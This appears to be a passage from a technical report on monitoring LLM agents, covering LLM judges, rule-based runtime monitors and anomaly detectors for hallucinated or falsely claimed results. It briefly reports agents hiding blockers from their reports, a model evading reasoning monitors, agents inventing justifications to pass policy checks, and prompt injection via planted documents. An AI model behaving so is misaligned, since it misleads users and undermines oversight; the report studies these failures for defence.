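An LLM judge, GPT-5, applied the six tests using the policy, the benchmark's expected outcome and the full transcript. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that it had marked as corrupt successes and confirmed 93.8% to 95.2% of them for each agent, which measures the judge's precision. They did not check the runs that the judge had passed, so its recall is unknown. GPT-5 was also one of the agents assessed, so the judge may have been less likely to flag the kinds of mistake it makes itself.

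Even so, this judge seems to have done far better than Advani's, probably because its task was easier as well as because its model was newer. A judge can find a misstated policy by comparing the agent's sentence with the policy, both of which it can see. To find a false success, it has to reconstruct the state of a database from a series of calls. Advani's label check fits this explanation. Given the label definitions, GPT-5 agreed with the human reviewers 83.5% of the time when sorting failed runs into false successes, honest failures and ambiguous cases. That task depends mostly on what the agent claims in its closing message, which is in the transcript.

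Cao and colleagues also found faults in τ-bench. Some task definitions omit valid solutions, and the simulated customer sometimes ends the conversation in the same message that confirms an action, so the agent cannot carry it out. If τ²-bench has inherited such faults, a few of the runs Advani counted as false successes were acceptable, and judges that accepted them were wrongly scored as mistaken.

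### Obstacles that go unmentioned

An agent can also mislead a reader without writing anything false, by leaving out obstacles that blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models did this more often in two of the company's tests. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for the models, discusses the behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception".

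The finding is a reason not to expect newer models to remove the problem on their own. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the system card, that the new models did about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most other alignment tests.

Omissions are a particular danger at handoffs because the next step in a workflow often receives only the final report. A judge restricted to final reports to save money has the same problem. The error message about the missing file should still be in the tool results, where a judge that reads the whole run can find it. The agent's written reasoning is not a dependable substitute for the tool results. Mowshowitz relays that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

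### Where judges do well

Judges have a much better record on phone agents. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six judging methods with five models on 931 runs in which agents operated Android apps. People had labeled each run as a success or a failure. The judges' accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%, while always answering "success" would score 53%.

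The best result came from one of the simplest methods, which gave Gemini 3 Flash the task, the actions and up to 48 screenshots spread over the run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 87.2% accuracy here with a different method, while its best AUROC in Advani's study was 0.640. Accuracy and AUROC are different measures, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the evidence matters at least as much as the model. A screenshot of a calendar showing the new appointment comes from the app, not from the agent's account of its work. When Wang and colleagues added the agent's reasoning to three screenshots, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose by less than two percentage points and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's did not improve.

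Screenshots aren't essential. A method that works mainly from text descriptions of the screen reached 88.2% with GPT-5-mini. Like screenshots, these descriptions come from the app, so they give the judge a fairly direct view of its state.

Wang and colleagues' annotators decided whether a run had succeeded by reviewing the same screenshots and actions as the judge. If an app displays "message sent" and the server later drops the message, the annotators and the judge will both mark the run as a success, and the judge's error will be scored as correct. Before discussion, pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4% of labels, which is about how often the best judges matched the final labels. Those judges are therefore a reasonable replacement for a human reviewer, but neither can detect a failure that happens only on the server.

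Some newer judges interact with the environment to collect their own evidence, as well as reading the record of the run. Wang and colleagues cite two such systems, VAGEN and ProRe, and AJ-Bench, which tests such judges on search, data systems and desktop software. In the refund workflow, such a judge could query the payments database for the refund instead of relying on the agent's last message.

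## How does a monitor check the workflow's state against explicit rules?

A rule-based monitor is ordinary software that compares each run of a workflow with rules the developer wrote in advance, whereas a judge that queries the payments database relies on a language model to decide what to look for. In the refund workflow, the rules would require every run to find the order, check the policy, issue the refund and notify the customer. They would also require the database to contain one refund for the right amount afterward.

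Checking a process against explicit rules is older than language models. Companies use conformance checking to find out whether staff follow a procedure. As *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) explains, this method compares an event log with a model of the prescribed process and identifies each deviation. Runtime verification applies similar checks to a program while it is running, so an operator can still act on a violation.

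### The parts of the monitor

A monitor of this kind has five parts:

- an event log, which lists every model output, tool call and tool result in order
- a state record outside the model, which holds the facts established so far and the duties still open
- a specification, which states the steps and results that the developer allows or requires
- a comparator, which checks each new event against the record and the specification
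- the authority to pause the run

*Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) shows how these parts work together in an example where an agent looks up order 4821 and the returns policy, then proposes a refund. The monitor's record shows that the customer has not shipped the item back, so the monitor blocks the call, and the agent asks for confirmation of the return instead.

The state record is useful only if the model cannot write to it. Only tool results and direct readings of outside systems should update it. Otherwise, if the model falsely stated that "the refund has gone through", the record would show the refund as paid and the monitor would miss the error.

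The monitor has to intercept each proposed call between the model and its tools so that it can pause the run before the call executes. It also needs instructions for responding to a violation. *AgentSpec* (2025) defines a rule language in which each rule names a triggering event (such as a financial transaction), a condition (such as an amount above a threshold), and a response (such as asking the user to confirm).

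### What the log has to contain

For each step, the log should record the time, the input, the tool and its arguments, the complete result or error, and the source of every value. In the refund workflow, an entry might show that the order number came from the customer's email and the amount from the order lookup. If the log omits the source, a monitor can only search earlier results for matching text. That works for a long order number but not for an amount like 60, which may appear in several results with different meanings.

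Current tracing standards cover part of this list. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines operations such as invoking an agent and executing a tool, with fields for the agent's identity, the conversation, the model, the error type and the number of tokens. Recording message text is optional, so a log with the default settings may lack the evidence a monitor needs. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, reports that version 1.41 added an operation for a whole workflow, and that the AI conventions were still in development in May 2026.

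The fields also identify the software that ran, but TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* points out that they don't record who authorised it to act or within what limits. A developer who wants a rule about approvals will have to log the approvals separately, and probably the source of each value too.

Provenance systems do record sources. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends W3C PROV, a general standard for describing data, the activities that produced it and the people or programs responsible. It adds prompts, responses, model settings and tool executions, and links each one to the data it used and produced. To capture a tool's inputs and outputs, a developer adds one line above its code.

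Souza and colleagues use the example of a metal 3D-printing workflow under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. An agent chooses the print settings for each layer, and each decision feeds into the next. If the decision for layer 2 looks wrong, a user can query PROV-AGENT to trace it back to the prompt, the model's response and the sensor data, then forward to the later layers it affected. The user has to start the query, since PROV-AGENT has no rules and raises no alarm. Souza and colleagues demonstrated these queries but did not measure how many errors they help people find.

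A monitor's rules are crude when the log records too little. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a security benchmark, through an existing monitoring program. Their five general rules each required an approval before a risky type of action, such as deleting data or transferring money. At least one rule fired on 36 of 123 runs with no attack (29%), and the rate reached 79% in the banking tasks. AgentDojo's logs contain no approvals, so no risky action could satisfy the rules, and the monitor flagged these actions by type alone. Kekatos and colleagues propose a log format with twelve fields to fix this.

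A monitor can also misinterpret the log entries it checks against its rules. An early version of one monitoring system treated "ack" in a tool's name as a sign of approval, so it matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack.

### Five rules for a refund

The table gives one example of each main kind of rule.

| Kind of rule | Example | What the monitor reads | When it can fire |
|---|---|---|---|
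| Precondition | An email that announces a refund requires a confirmed refund | The state record | Before the call |
| Postcondition | After the refund call, the payments database holds one refund for this order and amount | The payments database | After the call |
| Ordering | No refund call comes before the policy check has approved the same order | The event log | Before the call |
| Provenance | Every order number, amount and reference comes from the customer's email or a tool result | The event log, with sources | Before the call |
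| Progress | No call repeats three times without a change of state, and the run ends within 20 steps and ten minutes | The log, the state record and a clock | At any time |

Researchers often write ordering rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. For any order o, the ordering rule in the table becomes

¬issue_refund(o) W policy_approved(o)

The symbol ¬ means "not" and W means "weak until". Under this rule, the agent must not issue a refund for an order until the policy check has approved that order, and if approval never comes, it must not issue the refund at all. The variable ties the approval to one order. Without it, approval for one customer's order would also permit a refund for somebody else's. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form to require a distance check before any travel booking.

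An agent that did nothing would satisfy this rule, so the specification also has to state what the agent must achieve:

F (refund_confirmed(o) ∨ refusal_sent(o))

F means "eventually" and ∨ means "or". Before the run ends, the agent must either obtain a confirmed refund or tell the customer that the shop has refused one. A monitor can't declare this rule broken halfway through a run, because the refund may still come. MENTOR therefore requires the agent to end the run by calling a function named "done". The monitor refuses the call while any duty remains unmet, up to a preset limit on the number of calls.

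### A refund that never happened

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on order 4471, a $60 purchase. The payment service is down, but the model announces success anyway.

| Step | Tool result | State record after the step | Duties still open | Rule that fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find order | Order 4471, $60, delivered | Order found; not approved; not refunded | Policy check, refund, notice | None |
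| 2. Check policy | Full refund allowed | Order found; approved; not refunded | Refund, notice | None |
| 3. Issue refund | "Payment service unavailable" | Order found; approved; not refunded | Refund, notice | Postcondition |
| 4. Notify customer | None, because the monitor holds the email | Unchanged | Refund, notice | Precondition and provenance |

At step 3, the preconditions and the ordering rule allow the refund call. After the error, the monitor queries the payments database, finds no refund for order 4471 and leaves the duty open. The alarm reports a failed tool, since the model has not yet said anything false.

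The model hallucinates at step 4, where it proposes an email that reads "Your $60 refund has been issued, reference RF-2093". The precondition fails because the state record shows "not refunded", and the provenance rule fires because RF-2093 appears in no tool result. The monitor holds the email, so it never reaches the customer.

A rule that checks only the order of attempted calls would have missed the failed refund, because the agent made all four calls in the right order and the rule doesn't check whether they succeeded. The specification therefore has to define a refund event as a refund recorded in the database, not as a call to the refund tool.

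In this example, the monitor can hold the email because the model sends it through a tool call. It can apply the precondition if that tool has a field for the type of notice, such as "refund issued" or "refund delayed". If the model told the customer in a chat instead, the monitor would have to interpret free text. MENTOR checks only tool calls, and Anand and colleagues say it is not suited to agents that talk to people as they work.

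### Checks before a call

Coding agents are a good test case for checking preconditions because software can easily verify whether a file or function exists. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,398 runs of one coding agent. In 9,595 of 120,801 tool calls (8%), the agent assumed something false about the environment, mostly that a missing file or piece of code existed. When the agent recovered, it typically needed three more steps.

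The detector StateMirror reads each proposed command, lists what must be true for it to work, and checks these conditions without changing anything. For example, it would flag code that imports "env" from a module that offers only "Env". If it can't determine whether a condition holds, it lets the command run.

On 2,508 labelled actions, StateMirror had a precision of 94%. Its F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, was 0.817, which implies it caught about 72% of the bad calls. The best LLM judge had an F1 score of about 0.60. StateMirror needed a median of 1.5 milliseconds per check and no model calls, while the judge took nearly 18 seconds. In live use on 79 tasks, StateMirror cut the agent's running time by 16% and its token use by 12% without reducing the number of tasks solved.

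Shan and colleagues found the actions for this test by searching failed runs for error messages. Bad calls were therefore probably more common in the test than in ordinary use, so the check may be less precise in ordinary use. The check also covers only whether a thing exists, so an agent that edits the wrong file passes as long as that file exists.

Business rules need a different kind of precondition. In the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found that 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures on these tasks left the database in the wrong state without any tool error. The researchers added four short programs, called gates, that read the database before each change and reject the change if the policy forbids it. For example, one gate blocks cancellations that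 the fare rules don't allow.

The gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% without extra model calls, and a larger repeat gave nearly the same gain. GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues ran that test only once and treat the result as suggestive.

The gates differed widely, which the average doesn't show. The cancellation gate was right in all 161 of its alarms and accounted for almost all of the improvement. Another gate was right only 5% of the time, so developers need to measure each rule's precision separately. Blocking a bad action also doesn't guarantee that a good one follows. On tasks where a gate fired, success rose from 14% to 33%, so about two-thirds of those runs still failed.

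The gates added little in the retail tasks, where the tools themselves reject forbidden changes. If a developer controls the tool, it makes sense to put the rule there, because it applies to every agent and person who uses the tool.

### Checks after a call

An error message does not prove that an action failed. A payment service may issue a refund and then lose its connection before replying. The refund may also take a few seconds to appear in the database, so a monitor that checks too early will wrongly report it as failed.

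Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) use three verdicts in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*: true, false and unknown. If the state is inconclusive, the monitor waits and reads it again. They also warn against checking only that a record exists. A refund of $6 instead of $60 also leaves a record, so the postcondition has to check the order number and the amount.

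The approach was tested on two simulated office tasks using Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, with injected faults such as lost replies and partial updates. At the highest fault level, an agent that retried after every error duplicated an action in 72% of runs on one task and 76% on the other. When software first checked whether the action had already happened, the rate fell to 20% on both tasks. Each figure comes from only 25 runs, but the difference is large.

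Reading the state back can also correct the agent's final report. In 144 matched pairs of runs, *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) found that postcondition checks reduced incorrect final claims by 28 percentage points. The reduction was 48 points for a DeepSeek model, 35 for a Qwen model and zero for a GPT model, so a developer can't assume the check will help every model.

Varied tasks may not have postconditions written in advance. *StateAct* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer, uses a second agent to check the result. This agent receives the original instruction and can read files and app data, but it does not see the first agent's messages, plan or reasons for stopping. It must find the result itself, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the first agent created. The second agent doesn't apply a fixed rule and can make mistakes, but it can't mistake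 the first agent's confidence for evidence, as some transcript judges seem to do.

### Checks on where a value came from

In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) tested a strict provenance rule that required every name, file path and number in the final answer to appear in some tool result. They asked three models where particular functions and classes were defined in 16 public code repositories.

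With an ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered correctly in 49.7% of runs and Gemma-4-31B in 48.8%, but none of these correct answers satisfied the rule. Elkoussy and Perez think the models often answered from memory instead of reading the files. Such answers still count as hallucinations here, so the alarms are right, but about half of the alarms would be useless to an operator who only wants to catch wrong answers.

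The rule is also too lenient in some cases. It accepted 21% of all answers, while an LLM judge given the same runs rated only 6% as fully supported. An answer can contain a real function name and a real file path but connect them wrongly. A refusal passes if it contains no names or numbers, which is harmless when the refusal is honest.

Calculated values also cause trouble. If an analyst agent calculates that costs rose by 8.3%, that figure will not appear in any tool result. The monitor has to repeat the calculation from the logged inputs, or the developer has to exempt calculated values from the check, which could let an invented percentage through.

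### Checks for progress, and the supervision layer

Progress rules detect runs that keep taking steps without advancing the task. A rule that flags the third identical call would catch the agent that kept recalculating a correct average. It would also flag an agent that repeatedly checks on a slow job, so a deadline is a better rule for that step. Budgets have to cover the whole run. Barke and Murali give the example of an agent that makes several purchases that are each acceptable but together exceed the user's limit.

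Yu and colleagues, who counted loops in seven models, propose a supervision layer that combines progress rules with other checks. It has three functions:

- comparing each proposed call with limits that the agent has already declared
- keeping a verified record of results and progress
- stopping the run if it finds a contradiction or a loop

Yu and colleagues tested the first function on recorded failures, not on live agents. In these runs, an agent refused a harmful request in words and then began to carry it out. They replayed the runs to check whether the layer would have flagged a call before the agent changed anything. The layer did this in every run, but their results table lists only four. The detector also reused code from the program that had originally scored the runs, which made a high detection rate likely.

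The replay did not include the loops, so it did not test how well the layer handles an agent stuck on a finished task. The paper's abstract reports zero false positives on harmless runs, but the results give no figures for those runs. Yu and colleagues expect the layer to add little delay but leave measuring it to future work. The design is sensible and resembles the other monitors described here, but there is still little evidence for it.

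### Enforcing a whole procedure

MENTOR, by Anand and colleagues, uses a language model to translate a written manual into ordering rules, duties and limits on the arguments of each call. Software then works out which calls would make it impossible to finish the task within the rules, blocks them and also suggests a permitted next step.

In one travel-booking task, agents often invented an urgent reason to justify a business-class ticket. MENTOR takes the facts about urgency from the original request, so an invented reason does not allow the booking.

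The table shows the share of tasks that an agent completed correctly in all five of its attempts.

| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini alone | GPT-5.4 mini with MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | Claude Haiku 4.5 with MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

The standard errors are 5 to 8 percentage points, so the small retail gain for Claude Haiku 4.5 could be chance. The overall pattern is convincing, though the same team built the benchmark. MENTOR needs a language model to turn free text into facts for the monitor. The most expensive model tested, GPT-4.1, cost at most 1.2 cents per task, and the added delay was negligible.

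Monitors of this type can guarantee that a run follows the rules, which an LLM judge can't. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) gives the argument for one such system. If a run has followed the rules so far, and the software releases a new call only when the run would still follow them with that call added, then the run follows the rules after every call. But the proof covers only the rules as written and the run as logged, and either the rules or the log may be wrong.

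How a monitor responds to a violation also affects the results. Elkoussy and Perez compared two responses on tasks with a fixed procedure, measuring the weighted share of rules each run satisfied. When the monitor blocked a call once with a warning, five of seven models followed the procedure better. Gemma-4-31B, for example, rose from 0.79 to 0.96, but Qwen3-Next-80B fell from 0.87 to 0.83. When the monitor ended the run after repeated violations of one rule, three of the seven models did worse than with no monitor or with warnings. In a real workflow, a forced stop can also leave a payment or an update half finished. This is one reason pausing requires a plan for recovery or rollback.

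### Where rules run out

Writing the rules is harder than it looks. To translate a manual into rules, MENTOR uses one model to draft them and another to write test runs and label each as permitted or forbidden. Software checks the rules against the labels, and a third model settles disagreements. Weaker models produced noticeably worse rules. Even complete agreement doesn't prove that the rules match the manual, and an error in them can do more damage than a single hallucination because it affects every run until somebody notices.

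The monitor must also be able to read the state. A shop can query its own payments database but may have no access to the bank's records. In workflows with several agents, even the order of events can be unclear. Barke and Murali describe an agent that takes control of a shared resource and passes it to a helper. One reasonable log shows the first agent releasing the resource before the helper starts, and another shows the release after the helper finishes. One log satisfies a rule against taking the resource twice, and the other breaks it.

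A plausible wrong value can pass every rule. Suppose a customer's email mentions two $60 orders, 4471 and 4417, and asks for a refund on 4471, but the model picks 4417. That order exists, belongs to the same customer, qualifies for a refund and appears in the email. The agent then checks the policy, refunds the wrong order, confirms the refund in the database and sends an accurate notice of it. Catching this error requires understanding what the customer asked for. An LLM judge could compare the email with the chosen order, which is a much narrower task than judging whether the whole run succeeded.

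Open-ended tasks have no fixed order of steps to enforce, but preconditions, budgets and provenance rules still work. StateMirror shows this for preconditions with coding agents that choose their own steps. For a research task, a developer can require a source for every figure in the final report, but can't say in advance which documents the agent should read first, how many are enough, or whether a third search on the same subject is careful work or the start of a loop.

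## Can a monitor learn what a normal run looks like?

A developer can't write complete rules for an open-ended research task, but may have thousands of logs of successful runs. Anomaly detection uses these logs in place of rules. The developer fits a statistical model to the normal runs, and the monitor measures how far each new run is from them and raises an alarm if the distance passes a threshold.

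Suppose normal runs of the refund workflow average 5 steps and 20 seconds, with standard deviations (the typical distance from the average) of 1 step and 5 seconds. A new run that takes 9 steps and 35 seconds is 4 standard deviations above average on steps and 3 on time. One way to combine the two is √((4² + 3²)/2), or about 3.5, compared with around 1 for an ordinary run. The developer can set the threshold at the score that, for example, 5% of a separate set of good runs exceed. This should keep the false alarm rate near 5% as long as the workflow and its users stay the same.

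This monitor flags unusual runs, so it works only to the extent that bad runs are unusual and good ones are not. It would probably catch an agent that keeps looking up the same invented order number, but it would miss one that refunds order 4417 instead of 4471, because that run takes the usual steps in the usual time. It might also flag a long but correct run that began with a rambling email about three orders.

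*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) reduces this problem by training a detector to check both whether a plan suits its task and whether its structure looks normal. The detector had an F1 score between 0.88 and 0.94 on test sets split evenly between normal and anomalous plans, and each check took 32 milliseconds. It might flag an agent that plans an exchange when the customer wants a refund, but it could miss a refund for the wrong order because that plan still fits the task.

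### Training with and without labelled failures

If a developer has labelled examples of failed runs, they can train a classifier to separate bad runs from good ones. Advani's word-counting classifiers detect false success this way. *TrajAD* (2026) also trains its detector on a data set that contrasts normal runs with anomalous ones. However, somebody has to find and label the failures, and the classifier may miss kinds of failure missing from its examples.

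A *one-class* detector learns from good runs alone. An *unsupervised* detector gets a mixture of runs without labels and looks for those that don't fit with the rest. (Some papers use "semi-supervised" for one-class detectors and others for classifiers that have a few labelled failures, so the term is best avoided.)

Someone has to check that the runs used to train a one-class detector were good, even though researchers often describe these detectors as label-free. Checking only that each run solved its task is not enough. Shan and colleagues found at least one hallucinated tool call in 32.3% of the coding runs that solved their task, against 46.6% of those that failed. A detector fitted to the successful runs would therefore treat some hallucination as normal.

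### How LumiMAS works

*LumiMAS*, by Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University and Fujitsu, describes a complete monitoring system based on this idea. The system processes a run in five stages.

1. **Logging.** The system records when the application and each agent start and finish, along with every model call, tool call and error. These events are common to most agent software, and the team tested the system on two platforms, CrewAI and LangGraph.
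2. **Measurement.** For each agent's turn, it calculates 35 execution features, such as duration, number of tokens, failed tool calls, repeated actions and length of output. A small language model also converts each piece of text the agents write into an *embedding*, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. **Reconstruction.** An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses its input into a shorter list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. LumiMAS has one for the execution features and one for the embeddings. Both read the run in order and keep a memory of what came before. A third autoencoder combines the compressed versions from the other two.
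4. **Scoring.** The autoencoders learn only from good runs, so they should rebuild familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones.
5. **Explanation.** If the score passes the threshold, one language model agent reads the log and assigns it to a category, such as hallucination, bias, an attack or "benign". Another looks for the agent that caused the problem.

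The team trained the autoencoders on more than 2,000 good runs from each application, so this step needed no labelled failures. Setting the alarm threshold did need them, because the team chose the value with the best F1 score on a validation set of 200 runs, half of them failures.

### Can it detect hallucinations?

The team built an application called HalluCheck to test hallucination detection. One agent answers a question about a short passage, a second decides whether the passage supports the answer, and a third tries to guess the original question from the passage and the answer. The team designed HalluCheck to show when an agent had hallucinated and how this affected measurements such as running time.

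This table shows the results on 100 good and 100 bad runs, with GPT-4o mini as the model behind the agents.

| Method | Recall | False alarm rate | F1 | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution features | 0.638 | 0.128 | 0.722 | 0.007 |
| Text embeddings | 0.632 | 0.200 | 0.689 | 0.013 |
| Combined | 0.646 | 0.116 | 0.733 | 0.016 |
| GPT-4o judge | 0.212 | 0.064 | 0.332 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o mini judge | 0.418 | 0.046 | 0.571 | 7.0 |
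| Repeating each agent's task five times | 0.842 | 0.474 | 0.727 | 24.1 |

The combined detector caught about two-thirds of the bad runs, three times as many as the GPT-4o judge, and took a tiny fraction of the time. The judges examined each agent's input and output separately, so they were more like step-level checks than whole-run judges. Repeating each task achieved almost the same F1 score as the combined detector, but it flagged nearly half of the good runs.

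The execution features alone did almost as well as the combined detector, so the monitor could detect most of what it detected without reading the answers. This may be because hard questions make agents both take longer and answer wrongly, in which case the monitor may be picking out hard questions. Comparing good and bad runs of the same task would help to settle this. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) makes this comparison with a within-task AUROC.

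The labels also cover more than this report's definition of hallucination. The first agent's answer counted as hallucinated if it differed enough from the expected one in wording and meaning. The second agent counted as hallucinating if it rejected a correct answer, and the third if its guess at the question was too far off. The team left out borderline answers and guesses, which probably made the test easier.

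The detector did much worse when the agents used o3-mini, a reasoning model. Recall fell to 0.59 and the false alarm rate rose to 0.38, which is not far from guessing. Solomon and colleagues think this is because o3-mini's logs are shorter and contain fewer recognisable patterns. The original result may not hold for current reasoning models.

### Why most alarms can be false

Half of the test runs were bad, which is far more than most operators would tolerate in a working system. Let π be the share of runs that are bad, r the recall and f the false alarm rate. The precision is then

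precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

With recall r = 0.646 and false-positive rate f = 0.116, the monitor's precision is 0.85 when half of the runs are bad. If only 2% are bad, 10,000 runs include 200 bad ones, of which the monitor catches 129 and misses 71. It also flags 1,137 of the 9,800 good runs, so only about 10% of its alarms are right.

The LumiMAS classifier agent helps because it can overrule an alarm by calling the run benign. In a test on HalluCheck, it reduced the combined detector's false alarms from 10 to 2 in 100 good runs, but it also reduced the bad runs caught from 63 to 58 in 100. It reads only flagged runs and takes about 6.6 seconds on each. The table shows the precision these rates would give.

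| Share of runs that are bad | Combined detector | Combined detector and classifier agent | GPT-4o mini judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 97% | 90% |
| 5% | 23% | 60% | 32% |
| 2% | 10% | 37% | 16% |
| 1% | 5% | 23% | 8% |

The judge has higher precision than the combined detector in every row, but it finds fewer bad runs. Which is better depends on how much harm a missed failure does and how many alarms people can review.

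The figures for the classifier agent are uncertain because they are based on only two false alarms in 100 good runs. The true false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 7%, which would reduce precision from 37% to about 14% when 2% of runs are bad. Operators need thousands of good runs to measure a low false alarm rate well. They should also reset the threshold for their own failure rate, because the threshold with the best F1 score on a test set where half the runs are bad will usually raise too many alarms when failures are rare.

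### Hallucination or attack?

The classifier agent is better at dismissing false alarms than at identifying the type of problem. It recognised 95% of benign runs and 78% of biased ones, but it misclassified most hallucinations and often labelled attacks as hallucinations. The attacks included instructions hidden in a web page and false documents planted in a database that the agents searched.

An agent misled by planted text may drift from its task or make false claims, just as a hallucinating agent does, so the confusion is understandable. The classifier's instructions probably make it worse because they count statements that contradict known facts as hallucinations. An agent that faithfully repeats a planted document can make such statements without hallucinating under the definition used here.

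Rerunning a step may fix a hallucination, but if the false claim came from a planted document, the rerun will retrieve the same document. A source check could help separate the two cases. If the claim appears in a tool result, the source needs investigating, and if it appears nowhere before the agent states it, the agent probably made it up. The check can't distinguish an attack from an honest mistake in a database.

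### What does 98% accuracy mean?

*Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher figures than LumiMAS. The team collected 4,275 runs of a stock market assistant and 894 of a research and writing assistant. (4,275 is probably a misprint for 4,725, which matches both the sum of the normal and anomalous runs and the number of prompt and model combinations.) They summarised each run with 16 features covering its path, timing, tokens, prompts and models.

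| Method | Training data | Accuracy, stock market | Accuracy, research and writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Labelled normal and anomalous runs | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| SVDD | Normal runs only | 96.5% | 89.6% |
| K-means | Runs without labels | 85.3% | 83.0% |

XGBoost combines many small decision trees, SVDD draws a boundary around the normal runs, and K-means sorts runs into clusters and flags the small or sparse ones. SVDD came close to XGBoost on the stock market data, so a developer might do nearly as well without collecting examples of failed runs.

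However, the labels don't indicate whether the assistant's answer was right. A run counted as anomalous if it departed from the path an annotator had set for the prompt, called any agent or tool more than once, or logged an error. A run that fetched two share prices with two calls to the same tool would therefore be labelled anomalous, while one that took the expected path but invented a share price would be labelled normal. Pathak and colleagues list missing details in the final answer as a type of silent failure, but don't include it in their labelling criteria.

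The labels also make the task easier. The most important features included the total number of steps, the number of different steps and the number of tools. A run with more steps than different steps has repeated something, so these counts nearly determine the label for repeated calls.

XGBoost missed 13 of the 438 anomalous stock market runs in the test set, and SVDD missed the same 13 and three others. Most of the missed runs were short and took a wrong path without repeating a call or logging an error. These failures are the hardest for ordinary software to notice, so a monitor would be most useful if it caught them.

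### Reading the model's internal state

The detectors described so far use only the log. If the operator runs the model on their own computers, a monitor can also read the model's *activations*, the numbers the network calculates internally as it processes text. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested whether these numbers reveal failed runs.

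Their corpus, SILENT-Bench, uses the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench. For the main test, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model released in 2024, produced 660 runs, and 64 succeeded. In most of the failures, the agent stopped before the task was done, often by passing the customer to a human.

The detector records the activations of the final layer just before the agent acts at each step. If hₜ is this list of d numbers at step t, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of each number over all steps in successful runs, the score of the step is

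zₜ = ‖(hₜ − μ)/σ‖ / √d

The bars ‖ ‖ mean the vector length of the list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This is the same calculation as in the refund example, but with 4,096 measurements instead of two. A run's score is the score of its most unusual step. The monitor raises an alarm if a run scores higher than 90% of the successful runs.

| Signal | AUROC, all runs | Airline | Retail |
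|---|---|---|---|
| Internal activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Length of transcript | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Text embeddings | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| LLM judge (Mistral-24B) | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

Counting steps needs no model, and on the airline tasks it worked almost as well as reading the activations. The activations' advantage comes almost entirely from the retail tasks. Naagarajan and Streif planned statistical tests against transcript length and text embeddings in advance, and the activations clearly beat both. They didn't plan a test against the step count, so that comparison is less certain.

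The judge labeled 99% of the runs as failures. This would make it about 90% accurate, because 90% of the runs did fail, but its labels don't help distinguish failed runs from successful ones. The judge's estimated probability of failure also ranked the runs slightly worse than guessing. Some τ-bench tasks require no change to the database, so a successful run can end with the same polite hand-off as a failed one.

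Many failed runs contain a tool error, which a simple program can find. When the researchers excluded these failures, the activation-based detector's AUROC fell to 0.624 (95% confidence interval 0.523 to 0.720). That test used 73 failures and 62 successes from a partly different set of runs. The detector is only slightly better than guessing on failures without tool errors.

Stopping early isn't necessarily a hallucination, so the AUROC of 0.787 is weak evidence that the monitor can detect fabricated values. However, some made-up tool arguments were detectable from the activations in a smaller set of 165 runs. In one retail run, the agent tried to exchange items from order #W0000000, a placeholder it had never looked up. The request was worded like any other, and its text embedding looked normal, but the activations were far from those of successful runs.

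Naagarajan and Streif also tested models on arithmetic and financial questions, where a failure was a confident wrong answer. Detecting these failures from activations gave an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.81 across seven combinations of model and question set. Transcript length did at least as well in three of the seven.

Scoring a run from its activations takes about a third of a millisecond for the small Llama model and needs no extra model calls. But companies that use commercial models through an online service generally can't see the activations, so they would need the provider's help or a model whose weights they can download. A provenance rule is an alternative for catching invented names and numbers, and it needs only the log, as *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) points out for figures. Such a rule should also have caught order #W0000000, if the number hadn't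 appeared in an earlier message or result.

Monitors with access to the model still raise false alarms. Naagarajan and Streif combined activations, text embeddings and tool errors into one detector, which caught 63% of failures but also flagged 10% of successful runs. They calculate that 25% of its alarms would be real failures if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did. They recommend using such a monitor to choose which runs people review first, not to replace the review.

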